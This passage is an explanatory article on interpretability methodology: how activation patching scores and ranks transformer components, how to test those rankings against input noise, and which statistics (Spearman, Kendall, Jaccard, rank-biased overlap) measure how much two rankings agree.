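# Testing whether rankings of model components survive small changes to the input

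## What patching measures and what a stable ranking is

Causal interpretability research tries to find out which parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour by changing those parts and measuring the effect on the output. It usually studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. A component is any part that a researcher can change: a head, an MLP, a neuron, or an edge, which is a connection from one part to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and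 Belinkov, 2024) gives a count of 32,491 edges. These are too many to study by hand, so researchers score every component, rank the scores and look closely at the top of the ranking. The value of that shortlist depends on whether the same components would rank highest if the input were slightly different.

### Patching a single prompt

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

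Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain attention head helps to pick the name. Setting the head's output to zero would be a crude test, because the same head may also carry the information that the text is English or that a name should come next, and losing any of it could hurt the prediction. Patching is narrower. It goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, the sentence above, and record its output.
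2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, a close copy with a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" will do, since the answer is then "John". Save the head's activation, which is the vector of numbers it outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite that one head's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream of the head then computes as usual.
4. Compare this output with the one from step 1.

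If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head was carrying information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses. Information the prompts share doesn't contribute to this change. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over simply deleting components largely for this reason.

The component score puts the comparison into one number:

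S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x) − Y(x with e set to its value on x_corr)

Here e is the component, x the clean prompt, x_corr the corrupted one, and Y a measure of the output. For the Mary prompt, Y is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. If Y is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 1.8 after patching, the head scores 1.2, and a positive score means that the component helps. A head whose patching raises Y to 3.5 scores −0.5 and works against the right answer. The sign needs checking whenever two papers are compared, because some subtract in the other order. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) do so in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, so helpful components have negative scores in their formula.

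The choice of Y also affects stability. Probability is a non-linear function of the logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. A small change to the input can move that starting point, so a head's score in units of probability may shift even though the head adds the same amount to the logit.

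Patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying effects that pass through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects their recovery. When the method is applied to a language model, a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin. They also note that a model can run the same sentence under both conditions, while a patient either gets the drug or does not. The score for one pair of prompts is therefore exact, with no sampling error, but generalizing from one sentence to many introduces uncertainty.

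### Three recurring tasks

Most tests of patching use a few behaviours that a small model can perform and for which a template (fixed wording with slots for names, nouns or numbers) can generate many prompts.

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Output measure Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | The second "John" becomes another name | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
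| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 1732 becomes 1701 | Probability of end years above 32 minus probability of the others |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | Probability of verbs that agree with "keys" minus probability of verbs that do not |

Wang and colleagues built their IOI sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), which fills a single template with a start year ending in 02 to 98 and one of 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage". The corrupted prompt uses "01" as the start year, which makes nearly every end year valid. A component that normally favours years above 32 when the start year is 32 will, once patched, favour years above 01 and push the model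 into error.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) studies subject-verb agreement by switching the subject between singular and plural and measuring how much this affects the verb through a single neuron. It uses six sentence structures, some with the verb directly after its subject and some with another noun in between ("The mother behind the cars approves"). Its output measure is a ratio of probabilities, while the difference in the table is the one Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use.

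### From scores to a circuit

A score for one pair of prompts describes one sentence, and researchers want to describe a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues spell out what they are implicitly after: the population mean

μ_e = E[S(e, x, x_corr)],

the average score of component e over the whole distribution from which the pairs of prompts come. Nobody can run the model on every possible pair, so the mean over a finite set of prompts serves as an estimate. Ordering the components by this estimate gives the ranking.

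The ranking may use signed or absolute scores. Wang and colleagues describe heads that push the model's output away from the correct name. A signed ranking puts such a head at the very bottom, while an absolute ranking puts it near the top. If a head's score changes from +0.5 to −0.5, its role reverses but its place in an absolute ranking stays the same.

The last step, selection, turns the ranking into a circuit, the set of components a researcher holds responsible for the behaviour. Some researchers keep every component above a fixed threshold, while others keep the top n by absolute score. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. When scoring every edge by patching would take too much compute, researchers estimate the scores from gradients.

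Each of these steps discards information. Averaging gives the same result for a head that scores 1.0 on every prompt and a head that scores 4.0 on a quarter of them and zero on the rest. Ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, so first and second place look equally far apart whether their scores differ by 2 or by 0.002. Selection records only whether each component made the cut-off, so a tiny difference in score can decide which components the paper names.

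Papers name specific components, often from a single ranking. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the effect of every attention head in GPT-J over many tasks and prompts, took the ten heads with the highest average, and proposed that these heads transport the information about which task the prompt demonstrates. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses the same method on models that process images and calls the top ten heads "the causal subnetwork" of a relation. *Representations in Motion* (2026) ranks the heads, patches the top k together for k from 1 to 30, and compares the result with patching k randomly chosen heads.

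A follow-up test of that sort is useful. *HydraHead* (2026) explicitly treats selecting heads by rank as exploratory and knocking out the chosen heads afterwards as confirmation. But knocking out the chosen set, or comparing it with random heads, can only show that these heads matter together. Neither test can show that the tenth head would still have ranked above the eleventh on other prompts, or that a rather different ten would have done worse. A claim that these ten heads, and no others, are responsible for the behaviour still depends on the ranking.

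### Patching in the other direction

The procedure can also run backwards. The researcher starts from the corrupted prompt, overwrites one component with its value from the clean prompt, and measures how much of the right answer comes back:

Y(x_corr with e set to its value on x) − Y(x_corr)

Zhang and Nanda patch in this direction. For the logit difference, they divide the result by Y(x) − Y(x_corr), so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Todd and colleagues use a variant that inserts the head's average over many clean prompts.

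Corrupting a component in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give different scores, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example. Suppose a later component fires only if heads A *and* B both give the right output. Corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks the behaviour, so A gets a high score. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong. If either head is enough, corrupting A has no effect because B still works, while restoring A restores the behaviour. The same head can therefore rank at the top in one direction and near zero in the other. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions estimate different causal quantities. These quantities differ by an interaction, which is the part of a component's score that depends on the state of the rest of the model. A disagreement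 between two such rankings is therefore not evidence that either is unstable.

Many papers call the first direction "noising" and the second "denoising", which can confuse readers because neither needs random noise.

### Four changes that pass for one

"Robust to changes in the input" can refer to at least four experiments, and a ranking may pass one and fail the next.

Input noise is a small perturbation of the prompt, such as a small random vector added to the embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter the model. The name Mary stays the same, and the model should still answer correctly. The researcher then repeats the patching to see whether the ranking changes.

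Rewording keeps the task but changes the template, for example to "Mary and John were at the store, and John handed a drink to". This hardly changes the sentence for a human reader, but it replaces several of the model's input tokens and moves others, including the first two names, to new positions. It may therefore be a far bigger change for the model than input noise.

Resampling keeps the templates and draws other prompts from the same source, such as one about Alice and Tom in a park. Méloux and colleagues use the bootstrap, drawing 100 new sets with replacement from one set of prompts and rerunning the whole procedure on each. Resampling doesn't change the population mean μ_e, so if the rankings differ, the sample was too small to estimate that mean precisely.

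Changing the corrupted prompt while keeping the clean one changes what patching measures. Take the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", whose answer is the first of the two names, and imagine a head whose activation encodes only whether the answer comes first or second. If the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John … Mary", the answer comes second, so the head's activation changes and patching it can have a large effect. If the corrupted prompt is "John and Mary … Mary", the answer is again "John", but it now comes first, as in the clean prompt. The head's activation is then the same on both prompts, and its score is exactly zero. The head can therefore fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom without being unstable, because the first experiment traces both the identity and the position of the answer, while the second traces only its identity.

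Published work on IOI changes the names in different ways. Wang and colleagues replace them with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change the second "John" to a third name, and Zhang and Nanda change it to "Mary". Rankings from these three set-ups can differ without any of them being wrong.

Noise can also be used to corrupt a prompt, which makes the terms easy to confuse. One method that Zhang and Nanda examine creates the corrupted prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This noise is meant to destroy information the model needs, whereas input noise should leave the model's behaviour intact. Méloux and colleagues vary the strength of Gaussian noise to produce different versions of x_corr, so their experiment changes the corrupted prompt and belongs with the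 name swaps.

### Stable scores, stable order, stable set

Even with the kind of change fixed, "the ranking is stable" has three readings. The scores are stable if each component's mean score moves little. The order is stable if the components keep their places relative to one another. The selected set is stable if the same components make it into the circuit. None of these guarantees the other two, as four heads with invented scores and a selection threshold of 0.5 will show:

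| Head | Original | Near tie | All halved | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Selected | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B | A, B, C |

In the near tie, C and D swap ranks and the circuit changes, although no score moves by more than 0.04. When all scores halve, the order stays the same, but C falls below the threshold. In the reshuffled column, every score changes and B moves above A, but the circuit stays the same.

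If the researcher had taken the top three heads instead of applying a threshold, halving the scores would not have changed which heads were selected, because a top-n set depends only on the order of the scores. Preserving the full order therefore preserves the top-n set. But the set can also stay the same when the order changes, because A and B can swap places inside it, and components outside it can swap with each other.

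That last possibility becomes more likely as models get larger. If a ranking of several thousand heads has fifty with sizeable scores and a long tail near zero, a very small disturbance can reorder the tail, making agreement across the full ranking poor even if all fifty keep their positions. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which checks a gradient approximation against full patching, reports agreement in scores, full order and top sets separately, largely for this reason. It cautions that two methods may agree well on the large effects and the top heads even though their full rankings are not interchangeable.

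## Choosing the input noise

Testing a ranking against input noise requires choosing where the noise enters the model, which prompt of the pair receives it, and how strong it is. Each choice changes how to interpret a reshuffled ranking.

### Where the noise enters

The simplest place is the token embeddings. GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researcher adds a random amount to every one of them:

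x′ = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each number in an embedding gets its own independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right size for σ depends on the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses noise of 0.03 for GPT-NeoX and 0.025 for GPT-J, scaled to the size of each model's embeddings and meant to destroy what the model knew about a subject. A σ of 0.05 carried over from another model would give GPT-J twice that much noise. It is safer to measure σ in units of the embeddings' standard deviation, as the rest of this section does. In these units, σ = 0.1 means noise about a tenth as long as the typical distance between an embedding and the average embedding.

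Researchers can make embedding noise as small as they like, so it is good for finding the smallest amount of noise that changes a ranking. Its weakness is that no text produces the noisy vectors.

Character and token substitutions are more realistic. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing words with function words, shuffling the letters inside words, or inserting irrelevant sentences. They left the answer options and the answer alone, so the right answer never changed. Deletion and replacement reduced accuracy most, followed by shuffled letters and then irrelevant sentences. For patching, they kept only replacement and shuffled letters, because patching by position needs two prompts that line up token by token. Even a typo can break that alignment, since a misspelt word often splits into more tokens than the original.

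Substitutions also have a minimum size, because a researcher can change fewer words but can't make a change smaller than a single typo. Substitutions can therefore show that a ranking survives ordinary mistakes, but not how close it came to changing.

The choice is easier in vision models, because pixel values are nearly continuous and adding noise to a photograph still leaves a photograph. Noise can push a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 255, and clipping it back makes the noise weaker in very dark and very bright areas. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which patches models that take both an image and text, corrupts only one of the two at a time. The same rule suits a noise test, because if the text stays fixed, any change in the ranking must come from the noise added to the pixels.

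### Which prompt gets the noise

Adding noise to the clean prompt alone can give non-zero scores to heads that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a head might only copy the embedding of "store" and play no part in choosing the name. On the original pair, its activation is the same in both runs, so its score is exactly zero. With noise on the clean prompt only, patching replaces a noisy copy of "store" with a noiseless one. If any later component uses that copy, the head gets a non-zero score and rises in the ranking just because it carries noise.

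Adding noise only to the corrupted prompt leaves the clean run unchanged and alters only the activation that patching inserts. This tests whether the ranking depends on the exact corrupted prompt, and is a milder change than using a different one.

Adding the same draw of ε to both prompts avoids the side effect. The prompts still differ only in the name, so the "store" head again has the same activation in both runs and a score of zero. If another head's score changes, that head or a component it works with behaves differently under slight noise. Most people mean this kind of change when they ask whether a ranking is robust, so the shared draw should be the default. Sharing a draw requires prompts with the same number of tokens. Two independent draws would be worse than noise on one prompt, because the difference between the draws is about 1.4 times as large as either draw.

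The same goes for typos. Both prompts should contain the same typo, and it should not fall on the name that distinguishes them.

### Checking that the model still does the task

Before ranking components under noise, the researcher should run the model on the noisy prompts without patching. The model should still give "Mary" the higher logit on the clean prompt and "John" the higher logit on the corrupted one, by nearly the same margin as without noise. If noise reduces the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.4, the model barely favours the correct name, and the heads that used to pick the name may no longer matter. A changed ranking would then correctly reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

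How much change to tolerate is a judgement call, but a limit of 10% on the change in logit difference seems reasonable if the researcher sets it before seeing any rankings. Dropping prompts that exceed the limit leaves those on which the model was already most confident, so the results should include the number dropped. Checking a single prompt can also mislead. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, found that GPT-2 small has a fixed bias towards "John", the more common name, which accounts for about 1 of a total logit difference of 3. The bias cancels if the researcher pairs each prompt with a copy that swaps the names.

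*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, already automates part of this. It separates prompt edits that change the answer, which can define the intervention, from edits that preserve it, which can test robustness. It warns users who try to define an intervention with an answer-preserving edit, since such a pair has no difference in behaviour to trace. Before scoring, it also checks that the two prompts have equal token counts, that the model answers correctly often enough, and that the logit difference is large enough to work with. The same checks make sense for noisy prompts. However, its robustness test only measures whether the patching score of a circuit the user has already found holds up on altered prompts, so a circuit could pass even if the order of its components changed completely.

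An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model computed it the same way. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer attention-only model on number sequences, damaged some of the numbers, and restored activations one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about twenty times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had the larger effect, so information had moved between positions. They found the same shift in pretrained language models. Removing up to all eight heads of a single layer left accuracy close to normal on average, so recovery doesn't seem to depend on a small group of heads. The damage was severe, affecting 10% to 90% of the sequence, and weak noise should cause much less rerouting. Still, a ranking that changes while the answer stays the same could reflect a real change in how the model computes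 the answer.

### How noise swaps two components

Take two components i and j whose scores differ by a margin Δ = S_i − S_j, with i ahead. A small ε changes each score by roughly the score's gradient times ε. The gradient ∇S_i is the vector of rates at which S_i changes as each input number changes. To first order, the noisy margin is

Δ + (∇S_i − ∇S_j)·ε

The second term is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian draws, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇S_i − ∇S_j‖. The two components swap places when this term falls below −Δ, which happens with probability

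P(flip) = Φ(−Δ / (σ‖∇S_i − ∇S_j‖))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a margin of 0.05 and a gradient difference of length 0.5:

| σ | Typical change in the margin | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 15.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 30.9% |

Doubling the noise from σ = 0.05 to σ = 0.10 reduces the margin from two standard deviations to one and makes a swap about seven times as likely. As σ grows further, the swap probability given by the formula approaches 50%.

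The two scores can each be very sensitive to noise without ever changing order, because only the difference between their gradients matters. Suppose both gradients have length 0.5 and σ is 0.05. If they point the same way, noise changes both scores equally and their order stays the same. The flip probability is 7.9% if the gradients are perpendicular and 15.9% if they point in opposite directions. Reporting how much each score varies under noise is therefore not enough to show whether their order is stable.

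The clean output Y(x) appears in both scores, so it cancels in the margin and leaves the output with j patched minus the output with i patched. Computing the gradients therefore takes only one backward pass through each patched run. If both prompts share the noise, the backward pass also has to go through the corrupted run, because the inserted activations come from there.

The formula covers random noise, which is much milder than the worst case. The Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so ε contains 10,752 numbers, and at σ = 0.05 its length is about 5.2. Almost all of that length lies in directions that don't affect the margin. If the linear approximation still held, a perturbation of the same length in the direction that changes the margin most would have about a hundred times the effect of a typical random draw. Passing a random noise test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a chosen perturbation.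 *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead checks circuits against every input in a continuous region.

### When the linear step fails

The derivation assumes that scores change in proportion to the noise. Garg and Beck tested a similar assumption about the model's output. They took the hidden state at the last token on the undamaged prompt, moved it part of the way towards its value on the damaged prompt, and compared the actual change in the logit with the change predicted from the gradient. The prediction was close at a quarter of the distance but inaccurate over the full distance, and much more so on prompts where the damage made the model answer wrongly. Errors on those prompts were about twice as large as on the others at the quarter step and about four times as large at the full step. In the last layer they were six to eight times as large.

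They interpret this growing ratio as a sign of curvature, since a difference in sensitivity alone would have kept it constant. They measured logits along the direction of real damage, and component scores under random noise may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that the linear formula is most trustworthy when the model passes the behaviour check.

Curvature does more than make the formula imprecise. Linear effects of noise average to zero over many draws, but the next term in the expansion doesn't. It changes the average margin by

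(σ²/2) · tr(H_i − H_j)

where H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of S_i and tr adds up its diagonal. Suppose this trace is −10. Spread over the 10,752 input numbers of the Mary prompt, that is less than a thousandth each. At σ = 0.05 it takes away a quarter of a margin of 0.05, and at σ = 0.10 it takes away the whole margin. No amount of averaging over noise draws will bring it back.

The formula fails in a different way near thresholds. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token may have a gradient close to zero, because a tiny change to the input hardly affects its attention. Somewhat stronger noise can make it attend to another token. The formula would predict almost no swaps up to the point where they become common. Rankings by absolute score have a similar problem near zero, where a score can change sign.

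The researcher can catch much of this by measuring the change in the margin for one draw of ε, then doubling that draw and measuring again. If the change does not roughly double, the researcher should stop using the formula and count swaps over actual noisy runs.

### Sweeping the noise level

A single value of σ can't settle whether a ranking is stable. In the table above, the same two heads practically never swap at σ = 0.025 but swap in nearly a third of runs at σ = 0.20, so two researchers who each tested one of these values could accurately report different results.

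It is better to test a range of noise levels than a single one, for example from 0.01 to 1 embedding standard deviations, roughly doubling at each step. Each level should reuse the same random draws, scaled up to that level, so that differences between levels don't come from different draws. At every level the researcher records the share of correct answers, the logit difference and the agreement with the original ranking. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing a range of noise levels, although they use the noise to create the corrupted prompt.

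A useful test compares the noise level at which the ranking changes with the level at which the model's behaviour changes. If the top ten heads keep their places until σ = 0.5, and the model starts giving wrong answers at about the same level, the ranking is as stable as we could reasonably expect. If the order breaks up at σ = 0.05, when the logit difference has moved by only 1%, the ranking depends on details of the input that the model's behaviour does not depend on. The plot can include noise levels beyond the point where the behaviour fails, but changes in the ranking at those levels are not evidence against it.

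### When the noise is the corruption

The best-known use of embedding noise in this field has the opposite purpose. Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Causal tracing patches activations from a clean run into a corrupted run of the same prompt. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", strong enough that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored one activation, or a few neighbouring ones, from the clean run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

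"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and drew it ten times for each of 1,000 facts that the model answered correctly without noise. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a run of up to ten MLP layers at the last token of the subject raised that probability by at most 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention layers at the same token. The paper concluded from this that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the facts.

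Causal tracing needs noise that fails the behaviour check, because without a large drop there is nothing to restore. Meng and colleagues found that one standard deviation of noise was too weak. This suggests how far a sweep of input noise can go, at least in GPT-2 XL with noise only on the subject. Noise on every token may do damage at lower levels.

They called their results robust under different noise configurations because the main pattern remained when they drew the noise from a uniform distribution, matched it to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, or extended it to the token after the subject. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one way of corrupting the subject, but the tests didn't measure how the scores would change if the original prompt were slightly noisy.

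The term "causal tracing" adds to the confusion because some authors use it for any clean-to-corrupted patching, with or without noise. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term for that reason.

### Gaussian noise against token replacement

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the way a prompt is corrupted affects which components look important. They compared adding strong Gaussian noise to the key tokens with replacing those tokens, for example by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to a prompt about the Colosseum.

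For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts and patched five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. Gaussian noise reproduced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had reported around the middle layers, but the peak nearly vanished under token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. In addition and subtraction with GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four, and in multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

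They also listed the attention heads in GPT-2 small that each method detected. With the logit difference as the output measure, the counts were:

| Task and corrupted tokens | Heads found with replacement | Heads found with noise | Found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| IOI, first two names | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Greater-Than, last two digits of the start year | 5 | 8 | 3 |

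On Greater-Than, the two methods mostly disagree, and the heads found with replacement fit earlier work better. On IOI, they agree almost perfectly, but the list of heads depends on which tokens are corrupted. With replacement, corrupting the second "John" and corrupting the first two names produce two lists containing nine different heads in total, only three of which appear in both. Reports of noise tests should therefore specify which tokens received noise and how much.

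The differences on IOI were larger with other output measures. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability, the noise method identified the eleventh head of the first layer as harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that strong noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. On clean prompts, the Name Movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. Token replacement preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, while noise leaves 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. They then restored the heads that direct the Name Movers away from the wrong name. This fully recovered the normalized logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise must have damaged something else as well. They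 call this evidence tentative. They recommend token replacement, with noise as a fallback where no suitable replacement has the same number of tokens.

The side effects described above would also distort a noise test, which is a reason to keep input noise weak. These results don't show that rankings are unstable under input noise, because both methods are meant to break the behaviour.

Several later papers replaced Gaussian noise with other corruptions. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used token replacement on the grounds that noise is uncontrollable, and *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* used meaningful changes to images and text. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that the noise method had fallen out of use, partly because the model can recover the right answer if the noise is even slightly weaker than in the original method.

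Later work has applied it to newer architectures. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that send each token through a few specialized sub-networks, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that fill in masked tokens. Both set the noise to three standard deviations, but the first paper computes the standard deviation over the whole embedding matrix and the second over subject tokens only, so the same multiple can mean different amounts of noise. Researchers who use this method can still test their rankings against input noise by keeping the strong draw that destroys the subject fixed and adding a second, much weaker draw to both the clean and the corrupted run.

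## Comparing two rankings

Every level in a noise sweep produces a new ranking, and the researcher needs a number for how far it departs from the original. Several measures are in use, and they can give very different verdicts on the same data. Take eight heads with invented scores:

| Head | Score without noise | Rank | Score with noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 |
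| C | 0.31 | 3 | 0.29 | 4 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 |
| E | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| F | 0.03 | 6 | 0.02 | 7 |
| G | 0.02 | 7 | 0.03 | 6 |
| H | 0.01 | 8 | 0.05 | 5 |

A and B keep their places. C and D, which started 0.01 apart, swap. E to H, which all score close to zero, end up in reverse order. No score moves by more than 0.04, so most people would say the noise changed very little.

### Agreement over the whole order

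Spearman's ρ is the ordinary linear correlation, computed on ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of components and d_i is the number of places component i moves. C, D, F and G each move one place, and E and H each move three, so the squares add up to 22 and ρ = 1 − 132/504 = 0.74.

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of components. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they don't:

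τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight heads make 28 pairs, of which 7 change order, so τ = (21 − 7)/28 = 0.50.

ρ measures whether components stay near their old places, and squaring makes it punish long moves heavily. τ measures how often two components picked at random keep their order. That share is (1 + τ)/2, or 75% here, which makes τ the easier of the two to interpret.

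Six of the seven discordant pairs are among heads E to H. If those four heads had kept their order, τ would be 0.93 and ρ would be 0.98. The low τ and ρ are therefore almost entirely due to heads that hardly affect the output.

*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) reports the same problem in rankings of about four million Wikipedia pages. One ranking is by number of incoming links, and the other is by PageRank, which also considers where the links come from. The two share 18 of their top 20 pages, yet their τ is only 0.75. By convention, rankings with a τ of 0.9 or more are treated as equivalent, and a τ below 0.8 is treated as a considerable difference. Among pages with just one or two incoming links, τ is only 0.31.

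His data also show the opposite error, a high τ for two rankings that disagree at the top. Two other rankings, by closeness and by harmonic centrality, have a τ of 0.92, the highest in the comparison, but share none of their top 20 pages. One begins with the United States and the United Kingdom, while the other is full of obscure entries such as "List of MPs M–N". The τ is high because the two measures agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages.

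Kendall's τ can misrepresent how stable the top of a ranking is. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If the top 26 kept their places and noise shuffled the other 118 at random, τ would average 0.33. If noise only reversed the order of the top ten, τ would be 0.99.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* compares two rankings of the 5,120 attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B, one from a gradient approximation and one from full patching. The overall correlation between the rankings is weak (ρ = 0.60), but they share 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

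### Agreement on the selected set

The Jaccard index ignores order and compares only which components each ranking selects:

J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

S is the set selected without noise and S′ the set selected with it. For the top four heads, both sets are {A, B, C, D}, so J = 1. For the top three, the sets are {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}, which share two of the four heads that appear in either set, so J = 0.5. The noise is the same in both cases, but the cutoff after the third head falls between C and D, which were nearly tied before noise was added, while the cutoff after the fourth falls in a gap of 0.25.

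| Size of the top set, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads shared | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shared, as a fraction of k | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Jaccard index | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

A researcher who picks k after seeing this table can report anything from 0.5 to 1. It is better to fix k beforehand and also show the values on either side of it. The last column is always 1, because a set that contains every head can't change.

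Many papers report the shared fraction instead of the Jaccard index, and the fraction is always at least as high. A fraction f gives a Jaccard index of f/(2 − f), so the 95% overlap in Llama corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.90, and a 75% overlap to 0.60.

The Jaccard index also works when a score threshold produces sets of different sizes. With a threshold of 0.30, the original scores select A, B, C and D, while the noisy scores select A, B and D, so J = 0.75.

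Small sets are very sensitive to a single change. If one component leaves a set of k and another takes its place, the sets share k − 1 components out of k + 1, so

J = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

After one swap, the Jaccard index is 0.50 for a set of three heads, 0.78 for eight, 0.80 for nine and 0.93 for 26. A single swap thus takes any set with fewer than nine members below 0.8, a proposed threshold for stability, while a set of 26 needs three swaps to fall below it. An index of 0.78 can mean one swap in a set of eight or about three in a set of 26, so the number of swaps should accompany the index.

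Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets of k components out of n share k²/n components on average. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for IOI contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Two random sets of that size would share about 4.7 heads on average, which gives a Jaccard index near 0.10. For two random sets of 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the index would be about 0.016, so the same observed index is further above chance for edges than for heads.

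Even this baseline may be too lenient. If every head that matters for a task is in the last four layers, the top heads in both rankings will come from the same 48, and two random sets of 26 from those 48 have a Jaccard index of about 0.37. A stricter baseline would use random heads with the same distribution over layers as the circuit.

Unrelated rankings have an average ρ and τ of zero, but the values vary widely when the rankings are short. For two unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of τ is 0.29 with eight heads and 0.06 with 144.

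Méloux and colleagues average the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits from their reruns. A noise test has the noiseless ranking as a baseline, so its main figure should compare each noisy set with the noiseless one. The pairwise average can be high even when the noisy runs agree with each other on a circuit that differs from the noiseless one.

### Giving more weight to the top

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which comes from research on search engines, avoids having to choose one cutoff. It takes the shared fraction at every depth, A_d (the third row of the table above), and averages these fractions with weights that shrink towards the bottom. The formula, as Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give it, is equivalent to

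RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

Rank-biased overlap measures how well two rankings agree for someone who reads from the top and may stop at any point. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets the reader's average depth, which is 1/(1 − p). For a circuit of about 25 heads, p = 0.96 would be a sensible choice.

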